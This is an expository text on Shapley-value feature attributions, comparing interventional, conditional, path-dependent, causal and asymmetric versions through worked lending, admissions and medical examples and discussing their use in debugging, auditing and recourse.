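For the other direction, we toss a biased coin for each feature, keeping the applicant's value on heads and drawing a random value on tails. Since the features are independent, this only changes the distribution of each one, so we can still calculate the model's average output. That average combines the values of coalitions of every size, with weights for each size that depend on the coin's bias. Repeating the calculation with n + 1 different biases gives n + 1 equations, which we can solve for the total value of the coalitions of each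 size. The Shapley formula gives all coalitions of the same size the same weight, so we can calculate the Shapley value from these totals alone.

Exact attributions are therefore tractable for linear regressions and decision trees with independent features, but #P-hard for logistic regression. A logistic regression passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability, and no known shortcut gives the exact average of that probability over all combinations of features. Explaining the weighted sum itself, the log-odds, avoids this difficulty because the formula for linear models then applies.

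When features are dependent, the two expectations differ sharply in how hard they are to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues found the conditional one intractable even for very simple models if the features follow a naive Bayes distribution, in which they are related only through one shared cause. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two expectations directly, with some results for hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unobserved states generates the features one after another.

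| Model | Distribution of the features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree or sum of trees | independent | polynomial | polynomial |
| The same | the rows of a dataset | polynomial | NP-hard |
| The same | hidden Markov model | polynomial | #P-hard |
| Trees that vote for a class | any of the above | intractable | intractable |
| Neural network | independent or hidden Markov model | intractable | intractable |

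The second row describes most analysts' situation. For a tree and a dataset, each interventional attribution is an average over comparisons with one person at a time, and each comparison is easy to compute. The conditional version can't be split this way, because each coalition averages over a different group of people.

The conditional version can be tractable even when features are dependent. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (2024) gives a polynomial-time method for decision trees when the features form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it, though few tables of applicants have such a simple structure.

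Shapley values are harder to compute for trees that vote than for trees whose outputs are added, because software can no longer explain each tree separately and add the results. Marzouk and colleagues proved this by turning an NP-hard problem into an attribution. The problem is to decide whether m logical clauses, such as "A or B or not C", can all be true at once. For each clause, they build a tree that votes 1 if the clause holds and an extra feature equals 1, and votes 0 otherwise. They then add m − 1 trees that always vote 0, so that a majority for 1 requires every clause to hold. The letters and the extra feature are all 1 in the explained input and all 0 in the baseline, so each coalition of letters makes those letters true and the rest false. The extra feature has a positive attribution exactly when at least one such coalition makes every clause true, so a fast method for calculating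 the attribution would also solve the logical problem.

These results describe how the worst cases behave as models grow. With ten features, a computer can go through all 1,024 coalitions, but for a large neural network even attributions against a single baseline are intractable, so analysts have to use approximations such as Kernel SHAP.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP comes in a path-dependent and an interventional version. Both work through each tree separately and add up the results, so a single small tree can show how they differ. Suppose a lender trains a tree on the hundred imaginary people from the earlier table, of whom 45 are high on both education and income, 45 are low on both, five are high only on education, and five are high only on income. The tree first checks education and gives a score of 0 if it is low. Otherwise it checks income, and gives 10 if income is high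 and 0 if it is low. We want to explain why an applicant who is high on both gets a score of 10 when the average is 4.5.

To compute a coalition's value, path-dependent TreeSHAP starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a present feature, it follows the branch that matches the applicant's value. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and averages the results, weighting each branch by the fraction of training records reaching the split that went down it.

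With only education present, the algorithm takes the high-education branch. Of the 50 training records there, 45 have high incomes, so the value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. With only income present, it follows both branches at the education split, weighting each by one half. The low-education branch gives 0 and the other gives 10, so the value is 5.

| | Path-dependent | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
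| Neither feature | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Education only | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Income only | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Both features | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attribution to education | 4.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Attribution to income | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |

In the path-dependent game, the value of education is the same as in the conditional game, and the value of income is the same as in the interventional game. The records that reach the income split have already passed the education split, so their shares describe incomes among people with high education. But at the top of the tree, the algorithm uses the shares for everybody, even though 90 per cent of people with high incomes also have high education. So whether the weights reflect the link between two features depends on which one the tree splits on first.

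Education and income have the same effect on the scores from the lender's tree and are distributed symmetrically in the data, so the interventional and conditional expectations give them equal credit. The path-dependent version gives education more than six times as much credit as income because the tree splits on education first. If it split on income first, every score would be the same, but the two path-dependent attributions would be swapped. Both features make equally good first splits, so the training procedure doesn't favor either order.

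*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes the path-dependent version as an attempt to estimate conditional attributions. It can't match them in general, because a feature that never appears in a tree receives 0 even if it is closely correlated with one that does. Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example of the error, and their hardness result for datasets implies that no corrected version of the algorithm could be both exact and polynomial-time unless #P-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time. When features are independent, the path-dependent game agrees with the interventional one.

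### Interventional TreeSHAP on the same tree

Interventional TreeSHAP compares the applicant with one background person at a time, sending both records down the tree together. If both would take the same branch at a split, it follows that branch. If they would take different branches, it follows the applicant's for coalitions that contain the feature tested at that split and the background person's for coalitions that don't. The source code of shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, keeps two lists along each path, one for features taken from the applicant and one for features taken from the background person. If a listed feature is tested again further down the path, the code uses the same person's value.

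A leaf with output c then counts only for coalitions that contain all the features on the applicant's list and none on the background person's list. If the applicant's list has a features and the background person's list has b, the Shapley formula adds c × (a − 1)!b!/(a + b)! to each feature on the applicant's list and subtracts c × a!(b − 1)!/(a + b)! from each feature on the background person's list. The algorithm sums these amounts over the leaves without listing the coalitions.

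In the lender's tree, only one leaf has an output other than 0.

| Background person | Number | Applicant's list at the leaf worth 10 | To education | To income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low education, low income | 45 | education, income | 5 | 5 |
| Low education, high income | 5 | education | 10 | 0 |
| High education, low income | 5 | income | 0 | 10 |
| High education, high income | 45 | none | 0 | 0 |
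| Weighted average | | | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Reversing the order of the splits doesn't change the result, because the algorithm averages the model's outputs, which don't depend on how the tree is arranged. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives what it describes as the first complete proof that the algorithm works, partly so that users don't have to treat the algorithm as "a black box to explain a black box".

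The interventional version needs background people because a tree usually doesn't store enough information. The lender's tree doesn't split on income for people with low education, so it doesn't store how many of them have high incomes. The interventional version's running time grows with the number of trees, leaves and background people. The path-dependent version's running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth. For trees of depth 6, ignoring constant factors, the interventional version is slower when there are more than 36 background people. Using fewer background people saves time but makes the attributions noisier.

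*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* describes a way to avoid this problem for CatBoost, a package whose trees make the same check at every node of a level. In these trees, the training records at the leaves give the frequency of every combination of answers. The paper's method uses these frequencies to calculate each leaf's interventional attributions once and store them in a table. Explaining a new applicant then takes only one lookup per tree, with no background sample.

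### Two trees that compute the same function

The same paper shows that path-dependent TreeSHAP can reverse the ranking of two features without any change in the predictions. The paper's model outputs 2.03 if the second feature is negative (34 per cent of the data). If the second feature is positive, the model outputs 1 when the first is negative (27 per cent) and 2 when the first is positive (39 per cent). Nearly all the data with a negative second feature also have a negative first feature.

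One tree splits on the second feature at its root and the other on the first, but both give the same output for every input. For inputs whose output is 1, which is 0.74 below average, the paper's figures imply the following attributions.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, splitting on the second feature first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, splitting on the first feature first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
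| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

The paper's example uses numbers chosen to make the two first splits almost equally good by the usual criteria, so the training algorithm could produce either tree from slightly different samples. A lender that retrained its model might give 27 per cent of its applicants a different main reason for the same score. Collecting more data wouldn't solve the problem, because the two sets of attributions converge to different values.

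There is also no simple correction for the order of the splits. The feature at the top of the lender's tree received more than its interventional attribution, but the top feature in both of these trees received less.

### What the software does by default

The tree explainer in the SHAP package offers both versions. Since release 0.47, its default setting has been "auto", which selects the interventional version if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent version otherwise. Gnasso's description of the default as interventional is therefore true only for users who supply background data. For the lender's tree, the default setting would give 4.75 for education and 0.75 for income without background data, and 2.75 for each with the hundred people as background. The documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background records.

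By default, the explainer also explains a model's raw output, which is log-odds for a two-class XGBoost model. Only the interventional version can give attributions in units of probability. The tree explainer in shapiq is path-dependent by default.

The SHAP package can check that a person's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average. Both versions pass this check because both satisfy efficiency (4.75 + 0.75 and 2.75 + 2.75 both equal 5.5), so you can't use it to tell which version the software used.

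## Using knowledge of which features cause which

Neither expectation accounts for why education and income are correlated. If education raises income, a refused applicant might improve her score by taking an evening course, because the course could raise her income, which the model does use. If people with higher incomes instead buy more education, the course would not help.

The interventional expectation changes only the model's inputs, not the facts they record. By contrast, a government that keeps everyone in school for two more years changes people's actual education, and with it anything that education causes.

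Heskes and colleagues base their causal Shapley values on interventions in the world. They keep Shapley's weights and use the value function

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)],

where "do" now refers to people's actual education or income. Computing it requires a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects. Setting a feature removes the arrows that point into it, because its usual causes no longer determine its value, but keeps the arrows that lead out of it. Its effects therefore change while its causes stay as they were. If the graph has no loops and no hidden common causes, the absent features follow the distribution

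P(X_S̄ | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(Xⱼ | direct causes of Xⱼ), multiplied over the absent features j,

with any direct causes that belong to S fixed at their set values.

### One score, two causal stories

The woman in the running example has education 1 and income 1, and her prediction is 2 × income = 2. Suppose first that education raises income and nothing else links them. Giving everyone an education of 1 would raise the average income to 0.8, so v(education) = 1.6. Giving everyone an income of 1 makes every prediction 2, so v(income) = 2. The empty coalition is worth 0 and the full one 2. The attributions are

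education: ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

income: ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2.

Now suppose that income drives education. Giving everyone an education of 1 would not change what they earn, so the average income stays at 0 and v(education) = 0. The other three values are the same as before, and the attributions become

education: ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

income: ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.

The conditional expectation is the same in both cases. It is taken over people whose education is 1, and their incomes average 0.8 whichever way the arrow points. More data would not help, because the conditional expectation depends only on the model and the joint distribution of the features, which are the same in both cases. The causal values differ because they also use the graph, which contains information that the joint distribution lacks.

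In the first story, the causal values equal the conditional ones only because the model ignores education. If the model were education + income, the conditional attributions would be 1 for each feature, while the causal ones would be 1.4 for education and 0.6 for income. They differ because learning that someone's income is 1 raises our estimate of her education, but setting her income to 1 doesn't change her education.

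*Null importance* (2026), a paper on what it means for a feature to be irrelevant, includes a lemma that a feature with no causal effect has a causal Shapley value of 0. In the second story, education has no effect on the score, so its causal Shapley value is 0.

### Direct and indirect effects

A feature can affect the model's output directly, as an input, or indirectly, by changing other inputs. Heskes and colleagues separate these two effects each time a feature joins a coalition. The direct effect is the change in the average output when the feature is set to its value and the absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when setting the feature also changes the distribution of the absent features.

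If education raises income and joins the coalition first, its direct effect is 0, because the model doesn't use it, and its indirect effect is 1.6, because income rises. Income then adds a direct effect of 0.4. If income joins first, it has a direct effect of 2 and education adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives education an indirect effect of 0.8 and income a direct effect of 1.2.

| | Direct | Indirect | Total |
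|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Income | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Interventional attributions contain only direct effects, because absent features never respond to the present ones. Heskes and colleagues object that this leaves out root causes, such as genetic markers that affect a prediction through other features. The direct effects in the table can still differ from interventional attributions. Income's direct effect is 1.2, while its interventional attribution is 2, because in half of the orders education has already raised the expected income to 0.8.

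*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* makes the same split without a causal graph by using conditional expectations throughout. When feature i joins S, and R stands for the features that are still absent, its contribution is the sum of

model part: E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S] − E[f(X) | x_S]

dependence part: E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S, xᵢ] − E[f(x_S, xᵢ, X_R) | x_S].

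The paper argues that different readers need different parts. In one hypothetical example, a court uses a model that predicts reoffending from past offences alone, and past offences and race are associated in the data. The model part for race is 0, which shows a convict that the model does not use race. In another, a hospital uses a model that predicts heart attacks from heart rate and ignores obesity. The dependence part matters to a patient in this case because losing weight could lower their heart rate.

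The hospital example requires causal knowledge that the method does not provide. The dependence part would be the same if a lack of exercise caused both obesity and a high heart rate, and in that case losing weight by dieting might not change the heart rate. The paper states that causal relations are more intuitive than associations, but it uses associations because knowledge of causes is often unavailable.

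### Putting causes before effects

Another way to use causal knowledge is to restrict which orders of arrival count. The Shapley value averages over all orders, including those in which income arrives before the education that produced it. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps only the orders in which known causes come before their effects, and uses the conditional expectation as the value function.

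If education raises income, education must be added first, so it receives 1.6 points and income receives the remaining 0.4. If income raises education instead, income is added first and receives all 2 points.

These values still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy property, but not symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is undesirable when features carry the same information. If one feature completely determines another, symmetry forces them to share the credit, although it may be reasonable to give all of it to the cause.

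The table gives education's attribution first and income's second, for four explanations of the same correlation.

| Source of the correlation | Interventional | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education raises income | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.6 and 0.4 |
| Income drives education | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Something else causes both | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |
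| Each affects the other | 0 and 2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 | 0.8 and 1.2 |

The asymmetric method has no order to impose in the last two rows, so it averages over both orders. Heskes and colleagues criticise the result in the third row, where education receives 0.8 although changing education would not change the score. Combining their value function with the restricted orders would correct this.

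They also found that asymmetric values can jump when someone adds an arrow that represents no effect. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.5, and knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, so whichever feature is added second accounts for the whole difference between the output and the average. For an output of 1, the Shapley values are 0.25 each. Declaring that the first feature precedes the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 0.5, even if the first has no effect on the second. The causal values stay at 0.25 each.

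### Sex, income and university admissions

Frye and colleagues tried their method on a neural network that predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, such as education, occupation and marital status. This order is hard to dispute, since nobody's occupation determines their age or native country. Only one in 495 of the possible feature orderings meets the requirement. Sex had a fairly small conditional Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict several of the later features.

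The order can also run from effects to causes. Frye and colleagues used this order to look for discrimination in two simulated datasets of university admissions, where the raw gaps between men's and women's admission rates were almost the same. In the first, the university admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women only because women applied more often to the competitive department. In the second, men also received more referrals, which the data did not record, and the rates were 64 and 36 per cent.

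They trained a network on gender, test score and department for each dataset, then placed department before gender in the ordering. Gender's attribution now measured what it added once the department was known. It was close to zero in the first dataset and clearly positive in the second. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender some credit in both datasets, so they could not distinguish the two cases. The test depends on a moral judgement that gender can fairly affect admission through choice of department, and no attribution method can supply that judgement.

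For time series, the features are ordered by time. Frye and colleagues explained a network that detected epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole second. Asymmetric Shapley values fell by a factor of about 100 after 25 steps, which means that the later steps added little information beyond what the early ones provided.

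### What if nobody knows the graph?

The main objection to these methods is that analysts seldom know the causal graph, which may include hundreds of features. In the table above, education receives anything from 0 to 1.6 of the 2 points depending on the assumed arrows, even though the model, data and applicant stay the same. A lender could choose the graph that gives the most convenient explanation. Frye and colleagues acknowledge that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check that information.

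The reply to the objection is that a partial order is enough. An analyst who knows only that age precedes everything else can put age first and allow every possible order of the other features. With no causal knowledge, the method returns the ordinary conditional Shapley values.

Causal Shapley values can also work from a partial order, in which the analyst sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. The analyst must also say whether the remaining dependence within each group comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The software then goes through the groups in order and draws values for the absent features given the values in earlier groups. It also conditions on the present features in the same group if the group's features influence one another, but not if they share a hidden cause, because setting one would then leave the others unchanged.

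The two standard expectations are special cases of this procedure. If all the features are in one group and share a hidden common cause, the procedure gives the interventional expectation. If they instead influence one another, it gives the conditional expectation. An analyst who uses either expectation to measure real-world effects is therefore also making a fairly extreme causal assumption.

Heskes and colleagues applied the procedure to boosted trees that predicted daily bicycle rentals in Washington. Their feature groups, in order, were the long-term trend, the season and the weather. They compared 10 October and 3 December 2012, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and mild for December. The interventional attributions were similar for the two days, with most of the credit going to temperature. In the asymmetric attributions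 most of the credit went to the season, and in the causal ones it was shared between season and temperature.

Season clearly affects temperature and not the reverse, so this example is a favourable case for causal methods. It does not show which explanation people would find most useful, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies. They appeal to psychological theories of how people assign causes, but some of these theories support averaging over scenarios and others support blaming the root cause.

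### Genes and the stage of a tumour

Causal Shapley values need extra information that can be hard to get. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* studies 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or other recorded event. The model predicts survival without relapse from gene activity, tumour stage, age, gender and the tumour's location. The paper assumes that genes affect the stage, but does not specify why age and the other background variables are associated with genes or stage. It notes that causal Shapley values would require this knowledge, which clinical researchers often lack, and uses asymmetric values instead.

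It measures performance by the C-index, roughly the share of pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full model scored 0.754 and a model trained without the genes scored 0.731, so by this comparison the genes seem to add little. The Shapley values divide the full model's 0.254 improvement over guessing differently.

| | All orders | Genes before stage |
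|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age, gender and location | 0.033 | 0.019 |

Leaving out the genes lowers the score by only 0.023 because tumour stage carries much of the same information. Putting genes first gives them most of this shared credit, so their gain follows from the assumed order and isn't evidence that the order is right. Most of the gain went to two short summaries of the genes, and one of these was a prediction of tumour stage, so it was bound to overlap with stage. Gene activity in a tumour might also change as the disease advances, in which case some of the arrows should point the other way. The paper warns against interpreting its values causally without further assumptions.

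### Breakfast and blood sugar

Causal knowledge also matters when a feature has no connection with the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine a clinic that measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes. The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simulation, 15 per cent of patients have diabetes, and

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

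where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has standard deviation 10. What a patient ate says nothing by itself about whether they have diabetes, but it does once the glucose reading is known. Suppose the reading is 130. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, a healthy patient would average 93 and a diabetic one 133, so the probability of diabetes is 99 per cent. After 100 units, the averages are 125 and 165, and the probability is far below 1 per cent, because breakfast explains the high reading.

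Glucose is a collider, a variable caused by two others. Once we know a collider's value, its causes become associated even if they were independent before. This effect, called collider bias, gives a large breakfast a negative Shapley value, as if eating more protected people from diabetes.

Martin and Haufe propose to observe the feature of interest but intervene on the features already in the coalition. If Y is the outcome, the contribution of feature i is

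E[Y | xᵢ, do(X_S = x_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)],

averaged with the usual Shapley weights. Setting a patient's glucose by intervention removes the arrows into it, so breakfast no longer says anything about diabetes and receives 0. Intervening on every feature, as causal Shapley values do, would go too far here. Neither breakfast nor glucose causes diabetes, so both would receive 0.

For the patient with the large breakfast and a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is about 15 percentage points below average. The ordinary conditional values are −8.8 points for breakfast and −6.1 for glucose. The new values are 0 and −6.1, so they leave more than half of the difference unassigned. Efficiency fails because the method treats the joining feature differently from the coalition, so the contributions no longer come from a single game.

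The method also explains the outcome rather than a model's output. A good diagnostic model has to use breakfast, because subtracting its effect makes the glucose reading more informative. A negative attribution to breakfast correctly describes that model, and is wrong only if someone reads it as a fact about diabetes.

In a second simulation, with blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index, the ordinary values made a high body mass index appear to lower the risk of diabetes, and the new values reversed this. Martin and Haufe also used real measurements of eight proteins whose causal graph earlier research had established. One protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with the target protein on its own. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while the new ones stayed slightly positive. The protein result shows only that the new method agrees better with the simple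 association. The method also requires a full causal graph without hidden common causes, which is a stronger requirement than a partial order.

Collider bias could also undermine the admissions test. Suppose that preparation at school, which the data don't record, affected both the department applicants chose and their chance of admission. Department would then be a collider, and placing it before gender could give gender credit even if the university treated everyone alike.

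### Relations that hold without exception

Some relations between features are certain because a rule or definition creates them. A lender's table might contain both age and life stage, with every age assigned to one stage. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses such rules to exclude impossible inputs. Its software finds the rules in the structure of the database, the query that produced the table, or the data, and a user then checks them. To fill in an absent feature, the software draws only from combinations of values that obey the rules.

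One example is a rejected loan applicant aged 35. Kernel SHAP ranked life stage as the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.23. Its calculation combined an age of 35 with the life stage "older". Applying the rule reduced the attribution of life stage to 0 and made age the most important feature.

Lee and colleagues then tested a model that outputs 1 for ages above 50 and adds an arbitrary amount whenever age and life stage contradict each other, which never happens with real applicants.

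| Method | Coalitions with contradictory inputs |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 31.8% |
| Manifold-based method | 5.1% |
| Estimated conditional distribution | 4.8% |
| RelShap | 0% |

Only RelShap always gave age the larger attribution. The test favors RelShap because the penalty applies only to impossible inputs, which RelShap is guaranteed never to create. The test still shows that even a small share of impossible inputs can distort an explanation if the model gives strange outputs for them.

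Even when impossible inputs are excluded, a feature the model doesn't use can receive a nonzero attribution. When life stage is the only known feature, the rule restricts the possible ages, so life stage can receive credit for the information it provides about age. With only these two features, the restricted draws are the same as those used for the conditional expectation, but the software doesn't have to estimate a distribution.

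Lee and colleagues warn that rules found in small tables can be accidental. Their software has an optional mode that traces each row back to the original records. In the loan example, only one applicant is 35, so knowing the age determines the rest of the row, including employment and total transactions. The same problem arose when filtering on a unique value left nobody else to average over. A second 35-year-old with a different job would break the link between age and employment, but age would still determine life stage because that link holds by definition.

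## Which expectation suits which question, and what neither can show

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that the right expectation depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional expectation for finding out how a particular model works and the conditional expectation for using a model to learn about the world. They were answering Kumar and colleagues, who had called the choice a "catch-22" because both options have serious faults.

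### Deaths, loans and genes

Chen and colleagues support their argument with three studies of linear models. One used health survey records from 25,535 Americans to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, so the interventional attribution to body mass index was 0 for everyone. When Chen and colleagues included body mass index among the features to be explained, its conditional attributions were clearly nonzero and the other features became relatively less important. Only the conditional explanation reflected the link between body mass index and the features in the model.

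The loan study used Lending Club data and a logistic regression that predicted default. For each applicant, Chen and colleagues ranked the features by attribution, set them to their average values one at a time, up to ten features, and recorded the change in the predicted log-odds of default. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one.

This result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds are a linear function of the features. Setting feature i to its mean while holding the rest fixed lowers them by βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is exactly the interventional attribution, so no other ranking can lower the risk faster. If someone in the running example has education 2 and income 1, the conditional attributions are 1.6 for education and 0.4 for income. Education ranks first, but setting it to 0 leaves the prediction at 2, while setting income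 to 0 lowers it to the average, 0. The study shows that the difference matters on real loan data, but it can't show that applicants should want this kind of ranking, since its features included age, which applicants can't set to the average.

The third study, on scientific discovery, used real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Chen and colleagues simulated each patient's response to a drug as the summed activity of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute attribution, once using interventional expectations and once using conditional ones. Both rankings found more of the 40 genes than a random ordering, which would find about four in every hundred genes examined, and the conditional ranking did better than the interventional one.

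This result occurs because, when the activity of several genes rises and falls together, the Lasso tends to keep one gene and drop the rest, and it may keep the wrong one. A dropped gene has an interventional attribution of 0 even if it truly affects the response. Its conditional attribution can be large because its activity helps predict that of the gene the Lasso kept.

An elastic net adds a penalty on squared coefficients to the Lasso's penalty, which encourages the model to spread weight, and therefore credit, across correlated genes. Chen and colleagues found that interventional attributions recovered more of the true genes with an elastic net than with the Lasso, and that this was about as effective as using conditional attributions with the Lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while calculating the conditional attributions took six hours on a 2018 laptop. Their experiment therefore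 gives a biologist little reason to use conditional attributions for a linear model.

### Debugging a model

A developer looking for faults needs to know which inputs change the model's output, and in which direction. The interventional expectation shows this, at least on average over the background. In the mortality model, for example, higher systolic blood pressure lowered the predicted risk, which a doctor would find suspicious. Interventional attributions reveal this effect because they follow the model's coefficients.

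Attributions are more useful for deciding what to investigate than for reaching a conclusion. Kumar and colleagues list common developer questions, such as whether an error corrupted a feature before it reached the model, whether the model relies on a spurious correlation, and whether adding a feature would improve accuracy. If a feature's attributions all fall to 0 after a software update, a broken data feed is one possible explanation, but the developer still has to inspect the feed. To learn whether a feature improves accuracy, the developer has to compare prediction errors with and without the feature, because a feature can have large attributions and still make the predictions worse.

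Off-distribution inputs can mislead a developer, and so can preconceptions about how the attribution chart should look. Kumar and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson with a corporate data science team. Managers there judged a model useful because its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist told them that models use "a lot of complex math". Someone with that attitude takes a plausible chart as confirmation that the model works, but isn't alarmed by an implausible one.

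### Auditing for proxies

An auditor who suspects indirect discrimination needs to know whether the permitted features carry information about a protected one, and whether the model uses that information. Conditional attributions can reveal an association that interventional attributions may hide, but they can't establish that it is unfair, as we saw with sex and income. Slack and colleagues (2020), cited by Kumar and colleagues, showed that someone can also hide direct discrimination. They built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the unrealistic hybrids Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations looked fair.

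Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, compares a model's explanations for two groups by training a second model, the "Equal Treatment Inspector", to predict the protected feature from the Shapley attributions alone. If the second model does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently.

Comparing attributions between groups can reveal bias that cancels in the final scores. Suppose an employer's model adds a test score to years of experience, and women on average score one point higher on the test and have one year less experience. Men and women then have the same average total, but women tend to have higher attributions for the test and lower ones for experience. An inspector can use these differences to tell the groups apart.

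But the inspector can also detect legitimate differences. For a linear model, each interventional attribution is a coefficient times the feature's deviation from its mean, so the inspector can predict sex from the attributions whenever it could do so from the features the model uses. If men earn more, a model that uses only income will fail the test. A flexible inspector whose predictions don't depend on the scale of its inputs would predict sex equally well whether the coefficient was 0.001 or 2.

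Ferrara proposes a separate test of whether a ranking still depends on the protected feature among people with the same task-relevant features. This comes closer to what most people mean by discrimination, but the auditor must first decide which features are task-relevant.

### Advising an applicant

A refused applicant usually wants to know what to change. Interventional attributions help because they never credit a feature the model ignores, but Kumar and colleagues show with a simple model that even the sign of a feature's attribution can mislead the applicant about how to change that feature.

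The model has one feature, which follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)².

The average of (X − 1)² is the variance plus the squared distance of the mean from 1, or 1 + 1 = 2, so the average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 has a prediction of 2 and an attribution of +2. Her score is the highest the model can give, so any change to x would reduce it. But if she knows just that her x is above average and that it helped her, she might reasonably conclude that a higher x would help more.

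Comparing her with two other people makes the problem clearer.

| x | Prediction | Attribution | Change that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1 | raise x |
| 1 | 2 | +2 | none |
| 2 | 1 | +1 | lower x |

The people at 0 and 2 have the same prediction and the same attribution, but they need opposite advice. Switching between the interventional and conditional expectations wouldn't help, because they are identical when there is only one feature. The attribution correctly compares each person with the average, but we can't tell from the average whether the model's output is rising or falling at a particular point.

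A background of successful applicants gives a more useful comparison, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley formula averages a feature's marginal contributions, and that the effect of changing only that feature is just one of them. They contrast attributions with methods that search directly for a better outcome. Wachter and colleagues look for a similar input that the model would accept, and Ustun and colleagues restrict the search to features a person can change. The applicant may also need causal knowledge, because changing one thing in her life could change other features too.

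### Looking for causes in data

Scientists usually care more about the process that produced the data than about the fitted model. Many models might predict a disease equally well, and a gene that one of them ignores may still be worth testing in the laboratory. Conditional attributions are suited to finding such genes because they credit all the features that carry information about the prediction. Calling them "true to the data" is slightly too strong, though, because they still describe the model's predictions, even when those predictions are poor.

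Sharing credit also keeps redundant features on the list. *MinShap* calculates each feature's credit in the earlier chain, where X₁ affects X₂, X₂ affects X₃, and X₃ affects the outcome. A feature's contribution is how much it reduces the average squared error, and each step in the chain adds noise with variance 1.

| Feature | Contributions in the six orders | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
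| X₁ | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1, 0, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.83 | 1 |

The paper proposes replacing Shapley's average with the minimum, which leaves only X₃. That is the right answer for finding the shortest list of measurements that still predicts the outcome, but it could be wrong for choosing where to intervene, because X₁ starts the whole chain.

The minimum can also discard features that matter only in combination. Suppose two independent binary features are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the outcome is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Neither feature helps on its own, so both have a minimum of 0, although together they determine the outcome. The paper's assumptions rule out such cases, but a biologist studying interacting genes may not be able to make those assumptions.

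### Two quantities or one right answer?

Recent papers still take different positions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, from 2026, does not consider the interventional version, and the 2025 paper on the shapr package warns about it when features are highly dependent. Gnasso also works on the conditional version, but says it should not be presented as the only defensible one, because the two versions measure different quantities. Sarpong and Commey similarly consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct. They propose a ten-item checklist so that readers can see which assumptions an author made.

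Gnasso's position fits the running example best. Education's attribution of 0 correctly reflects that the model doesn't use it, and 0.8 correctly measures how much education reveals about the prediction on average. Neither value is a poor estimate of the other, but an analyst still has to choose which one to chart.

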